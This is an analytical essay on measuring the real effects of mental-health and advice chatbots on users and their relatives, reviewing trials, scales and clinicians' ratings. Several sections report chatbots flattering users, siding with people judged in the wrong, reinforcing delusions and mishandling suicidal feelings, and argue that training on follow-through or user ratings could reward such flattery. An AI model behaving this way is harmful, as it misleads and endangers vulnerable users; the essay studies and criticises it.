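Following advice helps only if the advice was good for that person. Suppose a chatbot advises two mothers to sit down with their sons that night and tell them how they feel. The conversation may end the quarrel in one family, but in the other, where the son becomes violent when he feels cornered, it may get the mother hurt. If researchers measure only whether the mothers followed the advice, they will count both cases as successes.

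A measure of follow-through can even improve while people become worse off. Suppose that a piece of advice lowers the depression score of nine in ten people who follow it by 1 point, and raises the score of the tenth by 12 points. The average change among followers is

(9 × 1 − 12) / 10 = −0.3

where a negative number means harm. If the developer makes the chatbot more persuasive, so that 76% of users follow this advice instead of 60%, the average harm per user rises from 0.18 to 0.23 points.

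The trial by Luettgau and colleagues could not show how people respond to bad advice, because the researchers filtered most of it out. They trained a separate model on experts' ratings to check every reply, and GPT-4o rewrote any that this model flagged. When the team reviewed the flagged replies by hand, they judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o's replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these replies.

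People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62% of those with the most serious problems said they had followed it. The researchers reasonably worry that users don't become more cautious when more is at risk. But following sound advice on a serious matter is not a mistake, and nearly all of this advice had passed a safety check. Testing users' judgement would require comparing how often they follow good and bad advice, which would be hard to do ethically outside invented scenarios.

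Another reason not to reward follow-through alone is that doing so could train the chatbot to flatter, if flattery makes people more likely to take advice. In an exploratory analysis, people more often followed advice from conversations in which GPT-4o flattered them or seemed to seek their approval, although sycophancy overall had no clear link with follow-through. The flattery may not have caused the difference, because people who invite flattery may also be more inclined to take advice.

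The developer might also end up with a chatbot that recommends whatever people already plan to do. The intention people stated straight after the conversation strongly predicted whether they later reported following the advice. To guard against both problems, somebody should judge the quality of the advice before learning whether the user followed it.

### Completed exercises and kept appointments

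Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Therapists usually set exercises between sessions, such as writing down a worrying thought and the evidence for and against it. An app can log each exercise a user finishes, which is a better measure of treatment than how many minutes the app was open. But the log entry is the same whether a mother thinks hard about why she lost her temper or types a few words to clear the task from her list.

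McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested Limbic Care, a CBT app with a chatbot that members of the team had developed. Users who completed more CBT exercises or lessons did not improve significantly more. However, those who did more guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then suggests an exercise to fit it, improved more in anxiety and daily functioning, though not in depression. But they had chosen to do these sessions, so they may simply have been more motivated.

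Appointment records are useful because they don't depend on the user's memory. If a chatbot encourages the mother to see a doctor and she goes, that is probably a good result, especially if she had been putting it off. Later visits are harder to interpret, because she may stop going when she recovers or when she gives up. Most chatbot companies can't see these records. They can count how many users tap a link to a helpline, but not how many make the call.

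The makers of Limbic Care did have such records for *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025), a study of 244 patients in group therapy at five services of Britain's National Health Service. Patients who used the app attended more sessions, dropped out less often and were more likely to recover than those who did standard exercises. But the patients chose whether to use the app, and people organised enough to set it up may also be better at keeping appointments.

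The randomised trial by McFadyen and colleagues shows how easily a developer could misread a change in help-seeking. After six weeks with the app, people said they were more likely to try therapy with a human, but people given only a workbook reported about the same increase.

### Phone and wearable data

Phones and watches can record steps, sleep, travel and calls without asking the user anything, so they can fill in the days between questionnaires and avoid errors of memory. But a watch that infers sleep from stillness may count an hour of lying awake as sleep. And if the mother forgets to charge it when she is struggling, the record will leave out her worst nights.

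Ordinary variation also makes small changes hard to detect. If her sleep typically varies by 60 minutes from night to night, and each night is independent of the last, the average for one week has a typical error of 60 / √7, or 23 minutes. The difference between two weeks has a typical error of 23 × √2, or about 32 minutes. Her average would have to change by about an hour (1.96 × 32 minutes) before a developer could rule out chance by the same 95% rule used for reliable change.

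Even a clear change needs interpreting. Going from four hours of sleep a night to eight is probably an improvement, but going from eight to twelve may be a sign of depression. Location data might show that she spent Saturday away from home, but not whether she was visiting a friend or avoiding her son. Comparing her with her own usual pattern therefore makes more sense than rewarding more sleep or movement in everybody. A step counter also can't detect how she speaks to her son, which is the behaviour that matters most here.

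### Does more use bring more benefit?

Chatbot use is the easiest behaviour for a company to measure. Suppose the mother sends ten messages in one week and sixty in the next. She may be preparing for a difficult conversation with her son, talking to the chatbot instead of to him, or becoming more distressed. The count is the same in all three cases. For the same reason, the worse outcomes among heavier users in the trial by Fang and colleagues don't show that those users had become dependent.

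The Limbic Care trial is more informative because McFadyen and colleagues randomly chose who received the more engaging product. In June 2024, they recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores. They gave 322 the app and the rest a PDF workbook with the same CBT course. They paid participants to complete weekly questionnaires but not to use the app or workbook. The table leaves out nine people in the workbook group who had been exposed to both products.

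| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Average minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Average fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Average fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Reported any adverse health event | 37% | 38% |

The app group opened their materials 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and spent 3.8 times as long on them, but did not improve more. Anxiety fell further in the workbook group, but the difference was not significant, and regression to the mean may account for some of it because that group started about a point higher. A big difference between the groups is unlikely, since the trial was large enough that its 95% intervals allow for a gap of at most about 0.8 points on the GAD-7 and 0.9 on the PHQ-9 over six weeks, in either direction. People found the app easier to use and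 more personal than the workbook, but not significantly more useful.

The usage figures contain errors, though probably not enough to change the result. About 10% of the workbook group printed their copy, and nobody could track how they used it. The researchers also discarded sessions of 93 minutes or longer for the app and 148 minutes or longer for the workbook, because people had probably left the screen open. They had planned to compare how much of the therapy people completed, but switched to time spent because they couldn't tell which workbook pages people had looked at.

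Within each group, people who used their materials for longer than was typical improved faster, by about 0.15 points a week on both questionnaires. The researchers take this as a sign that the materials helped and that the improvement was not all regression to the mean. They may be right, but people who are already recovering may also find it easier to keep going with a course. If extra minutes alone had caused the improvement, the app group should have improved more than the workbook group, though a minute with the chatbot may help less than a minute with the workbook because a conversation can take longer to cover the same exercise.

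Limbic's summary of the National Health Service study by Habicht and colleagues lists as a key takeaway that the app has "a more positive impact if used more often". That conclusion has the same weakness, because the patients decided how often to use it. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the two studies also differ because clinicians in the health service directed patients to relevant parts of the app, while people in the trial had no guidance. Use in the trial was also low. The researchers encouraged people to use their materials four times a week, or 24 times in all, but the app group averaged fewer than ten. An hour over six weeks may be too little for a better product's advantage to appear.

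To find out whether extra use helps, a developer could send reminders to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare both groups' symptoms a month later. If the reminders increased use but symptoms stayed the same, the developer would have a good reason not to reward use in training. In the Limbic Care trial, people spent nearly four times as many minutes on the app as others spent on a PDF, but both groups improved equally. Rewarding minutes would have scored the app nearly four times as highly as the PDF.

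## How can effects on family and close relationships be measured?

The son is the best source on how the mother speaks to him. Both people in a relationship know it first-hand, but most chatbot studies question only the one who used the chatbot.

### What the scales ask

| Instrument | What it covers | Who can answer | Used in a chatbot trial below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family Assessment Device | 60 statements on solving problems, communication, roles, emotional closeness and household rules | Each relative from about age 12 | No |
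| SCORE-15 | 15 statements on the family's strengths, difficulties and communication | Each relative from about age 12 | No |
| Family APGAR | Five questions on satisfaction with the family's help, affection and time together | Usually one person | Yes, with one caregiver per family |
| Couple satisfaction scales | How happy and secure someone feels with a partner | Either partner or both | Yes, with one partner per couple |
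| Inclusion of Other in the Self | A choice among seven pictures of two circles that overlap more or less | Either partner or both | Yes, with both partners |
| Parental Stress Scale | The strains and rewards of raising a child | A parent | Yes |
| Caregiver-burden scales | How far caring for a relative harms someone's health, finances and social life | The carer | Yes, though the product may not count as a chatbot |

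The Family Assessment Device and SCORE-15 would suit the mother and son best, because each could fill one in separately and a researcher could compare their answers. The Family APGAR is quicker, but it measures one person's satisfaction, which may rise because the family is kinder to her or because she has stopped expecting much. Parenting and burden scales are designed to cover only one side of a relationship, so a mother may report less strain because her son now spends every evening in his room.

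### Few trials, and mostly one side

Few trials measure relationships, and the one with the widest set of couple measures recruited individuals rather than couples. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) studied 258 people who each had a specific problem with their partner. The researchers randomly assigned them either to talk to Amanda, a version of GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist, or to write about a recent disagreement from a neutral observer's point of view. Each task took up to half an hour.

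Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction, and these gains had held or grown at a follow-up two weeks later. On most measures, Amanda did no better than the writing task. Straight after the session, people who had talked to Amanda reported less of a pattern in which one partner makes demands and the other withdraws. But if Amanda and the writing task had the same effects, and the 14 measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, so one isolated difference is weak evidence. The writing group was less distressed about the problem overall.

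The trial had no untreated group, so the shared improvement doesn't show that both methods work. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* also reports the researchers' warning that leaving out people who missed the follow-up may have exaggerated the benefit. Relationship satisfaction had already risen by the end of the half-hour session. The partner had done nothing new by then and may not have known about the session, so the rise reflected a change in how one person saw the relationship.

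In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked both partners in 36 couples to show how close they felt by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. They randomly assigned the couples to three versions of a chatbot that gave partners personal questions to discuss with each other. The basic version only posed the questions, the second added warmth and guidance, and the third also prompted each partner to respond supportively to what the other had disclosed. Closeness rose significantly only with the third version. Those sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, against 73 and 42 for the others, so some of the gain may have come from talking longer. The researchers measured closeness only before and just after the session.

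Jiang and colleagues also had two trained coders read the conversations and rate how much support each partner gave the other. The coders agreed closely. They found the most support in the parts of the session where the chatbot asked for it, which confirms that people followed the prompts but doesn't show whether they would comfort each other unprompted the next day. Such ratings are still valuable because they don't depend on either partner's opinion of the relationship.

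The largest trial tested a parenting programme. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a universal digital–human parenting intervention in promoting early childhood development*, randomly assigned 21 classes at a Chinese preschool, with 541 caregivers, to the programme or a waiting list. (This is a different team from the one that ran the four-week ChatGPT trial.) For two and a half months, a chatbot that followed fixed rules taught short lessons, while teachers and social workers led group discussions. At the end, family functioning was 0.64 points higher in the programme group than in the control group on the Family APGAR, which is usually scored from 0 to 10. Caregivers in the programme also reported 13% less violence towards their children. Parenting stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

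The trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the teachers and social workers, and it covered only children aged three to six. It also relied on reports from one caregiver per family, so the result would look the same if the lessons had changed nobody's behaviour but had led caregivers to admit to 13% fewer incidents. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that caregivers may have under-reported violence, and say that observing families directly would have cost too much.

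For people who care for a sick relative, the review *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* found only one adequately large international trial with a waiting-list control group. Its 274 carers used an automated educational programme, and after a month they felt 0.34 standard deviations less burdened than the control group.

Other recent studies of parents provide little evidence about effects on families. In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline in Reducing Anxiety*, 124 parents filled in questionnaires immediately after talking to a chatbot or a nurse, too soon for anything at home to have changed. Zhang, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being Among Parents*, tested a chatbot for parents of autistic children but had no control group. Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues (2026),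 in *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, measured parents' relationship with the chatbot rather than with their children.

### Affirming replies and the wish to make up

The best evidence on how a chatbot's reply affects a quarrel comes from Stanford experiments on flattery, published in *Science* in March 2026. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what users had done. On average, across 11,587 messages, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51%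 of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared affirming replies with replies that disapproved of what the person had done. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts, adapted from forum posts, and read a single reply. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

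| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

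Willingness to repair covered apologising, taking the initiative to improve things and changing one's own behaviour. Affirmation reduced it by about 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments, yet people rated the affirming replies roughly 9 to 15% better. Training a chatbot on those ratings would therefore favour replies that made people less willing to repair the relationship. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to that willingness, so changing the chatbot's manner or labelling it as AI probably wouldn't solve the problem.

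The effect was smallest when people discussed their own lives, which is the case that matters for training. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from affirmation discouraging repair and how much from disapproval encouraging it. Reply B, which comforts the mother and asks what led up to the row, falls between affirmation and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so the mother might read even reply B as agreement that her son was to blame.

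Someone may also intend to repair a relationship but fail to. Participants wrote to the other person as well, and 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but writing an apology for researchers is easier than saying it to someone's face. The mother may resolve to apologise and then lose her nerve, she may apologise so defensively that the row starts again, or her son may not accept even a good apology.

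More willingness to apologise is also not always better, because some participants in the live chats may have had nothing to apologise for. The forum had already judged who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but in the live chats the researchers had only the participant's own account, as any chatbot would.

### Two people, two scores

In interviews for *SpeakSoftly* (2026), which describes a messaging app for couples, one woman said she had voiced frustration about the plan for a Disneyland trip and her partner had heard it as blame. A chatbot that talked to only one of them would have got only that person's account of the argument. *ASIDE* (2026) describes a system that lets couples compare their accounts. Each partner separately corrects an AI's guesses about what both were thinking during a past text-message argument, then they review the two versions together. Of the 20 people who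 tried it, 13 had already used AI tools after a conflict.

Scores can diverge in the same way. Suppose the mother and son each rate how well they got on this month from 0 to 10, and both give 4. A month later, she gives 7 and he gives 3, perhaps because she has learnt to walk away from arguments, which she finds peaceful and he experiences as being ignored. A developer who asks only the mother records a gain of three points. A developer who asks both can see the gap between their scores grow from zero to four, but would miss that the son is worse off by looking only at the average, which rises from 4 to 5.

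A randomised trial should therefore estimate one effect on users and another on their relatives:

mother's score = *m* + *a* × *C* + *e*₁

son's score = *s* + *b* × *C* + *e*₂

Here *C* is 1 for families in which the mother gets the chatbot and 0 for the others. Without the chatbot, mothers average *m* and sons average *s*. The chatbot's effect is *a* on mothers and *b* on sons, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ cover everything else that affects their scores. If mothers average 6 with the chatbot and 5 without it, *a* is +1. If sons average 4.8 when their mothers have the chatbot and 5 when they don't, *b* is −0.2. Researchers can estimate *b* only by questioning sons in both groups.

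A mother's and son's scores are related because they share a home, a budget and the same quarrels, so the analysis has to estimate the correlation between *e*₁ and *e*₂ rather than assume it is zero. If the correlation is *r*, one pair provides as much information about the chatbot's average effect as 2 / (1 + *r*) unrelated people. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.33 people, and the 36 couples in the trial by Jiang and colleagues would count as 48 people instead of 72. The statistical models the researchers describe account for each person answering twice, but not for two people belonging to the same couple. That is another reason to want a replication of the closeness result, which the researchers already advise treating with caution because their sample could reliably detect only large effects.

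To study how relatives influence each other, researchers can use an actor–partner interdependence model, which predicts each person's later score from both people's starting scores. For a mother and son, the actor effect is the link between the mother's starting score and her own later score, and the partner effect is the link between her starting score and her son's later score. A partner effect may mean that her mood affects his, but it may also mean that his father's illness upset her first and him a few weeks later.

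### When harmony is the wrong target

All of this assumes that a higher score means a better relationship. In a coercive relationship, where one person controls the other through fear, it may mean the opposite. Suppose a woman stops objecting when her husband checks her phone and decides who she can see. The arguments end and the couple spend more time together. On the same scale from 0 to 10, his rating rises from 4 to 9 and hers falls from 4 to 3, so their average rises from 4 to 6. Asking both partners does not prevent this mistake if their answers are averaged, because the average counts his satisfaction with her obedience as a benefit.

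The trials tell us little about abusive relationships. Vowels and colleagues excluded anyone who reported violence or threats from a partner, or frequent insults and screaming. That was a sensible precaution, but their results therefore don't apply to the people for whom advice to be conciliatory is most dangerous. Even among the remaining participants, the chatbot Amanda did not consistently recognise possible safety concerns. A general assistant doesn't screen its users this way, and it may hear about abuse only if the user sees it as abuse.

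*SpeakSoftly* shows how a measure of civility can go wrong. Before a message reaches the other person, the app checks it for verbal aggression, meaning personal judgements, labels, commands or accusations. It then suggests a gentler version, and one mode awards points to people who revise. Only the sender sees this, because the designers didn't want the app to act as a referee, and the sender can ignore the suggestion. But the definition of aggression also covers "stop reading my messages", which is a command, and "you hit me", which is an accusation. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for reducing flagged messages, it could learn to talk people out of saying such things.

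A parent and a teenager can have conflicting interests even when there is no abuse. The mother's row might have started because her 16-year-old son wants to see a school counsellor without telling her what he says there. If the chatbot helps her talk him out of it, the house may be calmer and both may report a better month, but he has lost a source of help. Or the row may have started because she won't let him get into a car with a friend who drinks. A month of arguments may then be justified, and his low rating of the relationship should not count against the chatbot.

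Researchers can reduce these errors by asking each person directly whether they fear the other's reaction, can say no, and can see friends or get help without permission. A developer should treat the answers as limits, so that no rise in satisfaction can make up for one person becoming more afraid. Each person must be able to answer in private, since a controlling partner may read the replies or punish someone for them. Researchers must also get consent before questioning the son, who never chose to discuss his life with a chatbot.

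### Relatives as witnesses

A relative's account can be most useful when the user is a poor judge of how they are doing. Someone in a manic state may feel cheerful, active and purposeful, and would score well on the WHO-5 while sleeping two hours a night.

Anderson and colleagues cite reporting by the technology site Futurism on people who developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Families described weeks in which a relative relied more and more on the chatbot, withdrew from other people, slept less and became increasingly grandiose. In some cases, spouses and friends called the emergency services, and the person was involuntarily hospitalised or jailed. Relatives who read the conversations afterwards said that the person had counted ordinary supportive phrases as evidence that the delusion was true.

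Such accounts provide details that a company's logs lack, such as when somebody stopped eating or going to work. They can also establish the order of events, which matters because mania can itself keep people up all night talking to a chatbot. If the sleeplessness came first, the chatbot may have worsened an episode without starting it. The accounts can't establish how common these cases are, because families contact journalists when something has gone badly wrong. They also can't show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

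Relatives also miss a great deal. Some users live alone, and many young users tell nobody that they ask a chatbot for advice. Relatives may also have a stake in what they report. A controlling husband, for example, may complain that the chatbot has "changed" his wife after it encouraged her to see her friends. A developer should therefore treat a relative's report as a reason to investigate, preferably using the conversation and the user's own account, rather than feed it directly into training as a score.

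### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Some companies already have a way to contact users' relatives. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that include safety notifications to parents about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. In February 2026, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user might need more support. It reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures on what happened to the teenagers. In *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), OpenAI promises guidance to help parents recognise when they should step in, but again gives no data on outcomes.

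The number of alerts is a poor measure of harm. It depends on how sensitive the detector is and on which families switch the controls on, which may be the ones where parents and children already talk. If alerts fall after an update, teenagers may be safer, or they may have learnt which words to avoid or moved to another chatbot. The outcome also depends on how a parent responds to an alert, since listening may prevent a crisis, but shouting and confiscating the phone may cut the teenager off from help.

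The company could learn more from these features by following up. A week after an alert, it could ask the parent and the teenager separately whether the concern was real, what the parent did, and whether the teenager felt safer. Withholding alerts from a control group would be indefensible when a life may be at risk, but a company could send every parent an alert and randomise the advice that comes with it. This would show which advice works best, but not whether the chatbot conversations had helped or harmed the teenager, because every family in the comparison would have had both the chatbot and the alert.

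## What do clinicians' ratings add?

The mother can say whether a reply comforted her, and her son can say whether she treats him differently. But neither is trained to notice that a line in her message, such as "they'd all manage better without me", may be a sign of suicidal thinking. A clinician who reads the conversation should notice both the line and whether the chatbot ignored it and gave her tips on talking to teenagers.

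### Three rating tasks

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) lists individual responses, whole sessions and multiple sessions over time as units of talk therapy. Clinicians can judge a chatbot or its effects at each of these levels, using different evidence for each.

| Task | What the clinician sees | What she may catch that a user misses | What she still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one reply | The reply and the messages before it | A missed sign of risk, or support for a false belief | Whether later replies put it right |
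| Rating a whole session | The full transcript | Reassurance that leads nowhere, or a technique that doesn't fit the problem | What the user does afterwards |
| Judging progress | The patient, in repeated interviews, and sometimes records or relatives' accounts | Symptoms that the patient plays down or mistakes for good health | Which reply, if any, caused the change |

Clinicians' ratings of single replies are the easiest to use in training, because preference training already compares replies. Clinicians can also identify faults that users like. Scholich and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots validated and reassured people but gave too much directive advice without asking enough questions first. Users who want an answer may be pleased to get one quickly, so their ratings would not reveal the problem.

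A session can fail even if every reply is good. Ten kind and sensible replies might leave the mother with no better idea of how to handle the next row. Raters often judge a CBT session with the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which covers eleven skills, such as setting an agenda and helping the client to examine a thought. They score each skill from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66, and by convention 40 is the minimum for competent practice.

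Clinicians have to talk to a patient to judge progress. A psychiatrist would probably suspect mania in a patient who talked very fast, even if his WHO-5 score was good. These interviews take professional time for every patient at every follow-up, so a developer could use them in a trial but not for millions of users.

### OpenAI's clinicians and their verdicts

The largest published effort by a general assistant's developer is OpenAI's, and it concerns single replies. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed to the October 2025 update of ChatGPT by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the model's replies, or advising on the approach. They also reviewed the company's definitions of desired and undesired behaviour.

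Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 replies that the new GPT-5 model and earlier models gave in difficult conversations. OpenAI also ran automated tests, in which language models graded the replies.

| Type of conversation | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests: acceptable replies, previous GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 replies) | 27% to 92% |
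| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' figures are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A fall of 39% could mean that undesired replies went from 50 in every 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6. Either way, the clinicians still objected to about 61% as many replies as before.

The automated results look much better. In the first row, unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The difference may come partly from the comparison with another model and partly from the choice of test cases. OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled poorly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Regression to the mean applies here again, because a new model will tend to do better in conversations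 chosen because the old model did badly in them, even if it is no better overall.

The clinicians' ratings are therefore the more cautious evidence, but they are not fully independent, because members of the same network helped define a good reply.

### How much do clinicians agree?

OpenAI reports that its experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77% of cases. That sounds high, but two people who pass most replies will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

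κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two clinicians each pass 70% of replies, they would agree on 58% of them by chance, so agreeing on 75% gives a kappa of about 0.40.

1. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of replies and both would fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would agree on 58% by chance.
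2. Their actual agreement is 17 percentage points above chance, and the most it could be is 42 points above.
3. Kappa is 0.17 / 0.42, or about 0.40.

At the same pass rate, agreement of 71 to 77% gives kappas from 0.31 to 0.45. By a common convention, kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair and those from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate. OpenAI calls its experts' reliability "fair". The true kappas could be higher or lower, because they depend on a pass rate that OpenAI did not report. If the clinicians passed 80% of replies, 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.22.

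The bad replies matter most for training, and clinicians' agreement on them is lower than the headline figure. In the example, each clinician fails 30 of every 100 replies, but both fail the same reply only 17 or 18 times. So when one clinician fails a reply, the other has about a 42% chance of passing it. Training the chatbot to avoid every reply that a single clinician failed would therefore often mean training it to avoid replies that another clinician would have passed.

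Adding raters helps if the disagreements come from mistakes. If one clinician's rating has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three has a reliability of about 3 × 0.40 / (1 + 2 × 0.40), or 0.67. But clinicians also disagree on principle. One may like reply B because it asks the mother what led up to the row, while another thinks such questions should wait until she is calmer. Averaging hides that disagreement without resolving it. Written definitions can settle such differences in advance and raise agreement, but whoever writes them is choosing one style of support for hundreds of millions of people.

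### Differences that users do not notice

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that a model writes about worrying things a user said earlier. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone writes about ending her life on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question about medication on Thursday, the note lets the chatbot connect the two. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

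In tests that imitated high-risk situations across several conversations, OpenAI found that safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

The second comparison shows that a reward based on everyday preferences would not have rewarded the model for using the summaries. It doesn't show that people in a crisis would fail to notice the difference, because OpenAI ran it to check that the summaries did not spoil ordinary conversations. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five. Clinicians can instead rate only the conversations where a mistake could be fatal.

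Some faults may also escape users because spotting them takes knowledge of therapy. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) worked with ten practitioners for 18 months. Seven were trained peer counsellors, who support people by text using CBT techniques. They wrote instructions for language models and tested them on themselves in 110 sessions. The other three, all licensed psychologists, separately reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The team compared both groups' observations with professional codes of conduct and identified 15 ethical risks.

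Users would find several of these hard to spot. In a number of sessions, the chatbot labelled completely different thoughts "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT term. A client who had never heard the term might have found this insightful, but the psychologists considered it formulaic. The chatbots also handled suicidal feelings badly and reinforced some clients' negative beliefs. Iftikhar and colleagues point out that people who know something about therapy can correct a poor reply, while others are more likely to be harmed by it. Ratings from these more vulnerable users would also be the least reliable.

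The count of fifteen covers kinds of fault and doesn't show how often they occur. The models were also old, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2. In the simulations, a chatbot wrote the next reply at each point in public transcripts of people talking to human counsellors. The client's following line was still a response to the human, so the psychologists could not see whether a client would have objected to the chatbot's reply or followed it.

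### Scoring a chatbot as a therapist

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using live sessions. Sixty-five students with mild or moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism, each had one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and signalled when the chatbot should move to the next stage. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale.

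*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot reached the 40-point threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, while human therapists in earlier studies averaged 40.3, just above the threshold. The chatbot did better than the humans on general skills such as warmth and collaboration, but worse on techniques specific to CBT, such as identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting the treatment to the person. Users probably find the general skills easiest to recognise and reward.

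The comparison with human therapists is uncertain. The chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below the therapists in 17 earlier studies overall. But it was roughly level with those in the six best-conducted studies and 0.52 above those in the five of medium quality, so the overall deficit must come from the other six. The raters also knew they were scoring a chatbot, and they judged from text skills that the scale's designers expected raters to see or hear. Herbener adds that chatbots may need new scales that test for chatbot tendencies such as sycophancy. Few therapists agree with everything a client says, so a scale designed for therapists may not penalise this enough.

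A large number of raters doesn't make up for a small number of sessions. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus Human-Delivered Text-Based Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (2025), 75 professionals and trainees read two transcripts, one from a psychiatrist and one from ChatGPT. According to Psychiatric News (2025), they did not know that AI was involved, and 43% called the psychiatrist very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. The result is good evidence about those two sessions, but it can't show how the psychiatrist or ChatGPT would do with other patients.

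The most favourable result for AI comes from Limbic, the company behind the Limbic Care app. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, randomly assigned 227 people to a session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with Limbic's software guiding its clinical reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who had conducted the sessions. By the company's account, they rated the guided models above both the ordinary models and the human therapists. Participants' ratings of the guided models and the human therapists were statistically indistinguishable. The clinicians may have detected a real difference that participants missed, or they may have rewarded adherence to textbook technique that made no difference to participants.

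### Do patients of higher-rated therapists do better?

Studies of human therapists give some support to the second explanation. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) combined 36 studies of therapists' competence or their adherence to a treatment method. The average correlation between rated competence and patients' outcomes was 0.07, which was not distinguishable from zero. Even if the true correlation were 0.07, rated competence would account for only about half of one per cent of the variation in outcomes.

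This does not prove that skill is unimportant. Studies of this kind often use trained and supervised therapists, who may all be good enough that the remaining differences matter little. Noisy ratings also make real correlations look smaller. If the true correlation were 0.20, and the reliability were 0.40 for the ratings and 0.84 for the outcome questionnaire, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.12 (0.20 × √(0.40 × 0.84)).

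Chatbots vary more than supervised therapists do, and their worst replies can be much worse, for instance when they encourage a delusion. Clinicians' ratings are therefore probably more useful for ruling out dangerous replies than for ranking good ones. Developers have good reason to penalise a reply that several clinicians consider unsafe, but much less reason to think that training a chatbot to score 55 instead of 45 on the Cognitive Therapy Scale will benefit patients.

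Limbic's outcome data can't settle the question. Among people who used its app outside the trial, 52% of those with the most exposure to the clinical software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the software is most active during structured therapeutic sessions, so exposure depended on how people used the app, and the comparison has the same weakness as Limbic's earlier finding about heavier use. A better test would randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot that clinicians rate differently. Weeks later, interviewers who didn't know which version each person had used would assess the users' progress.

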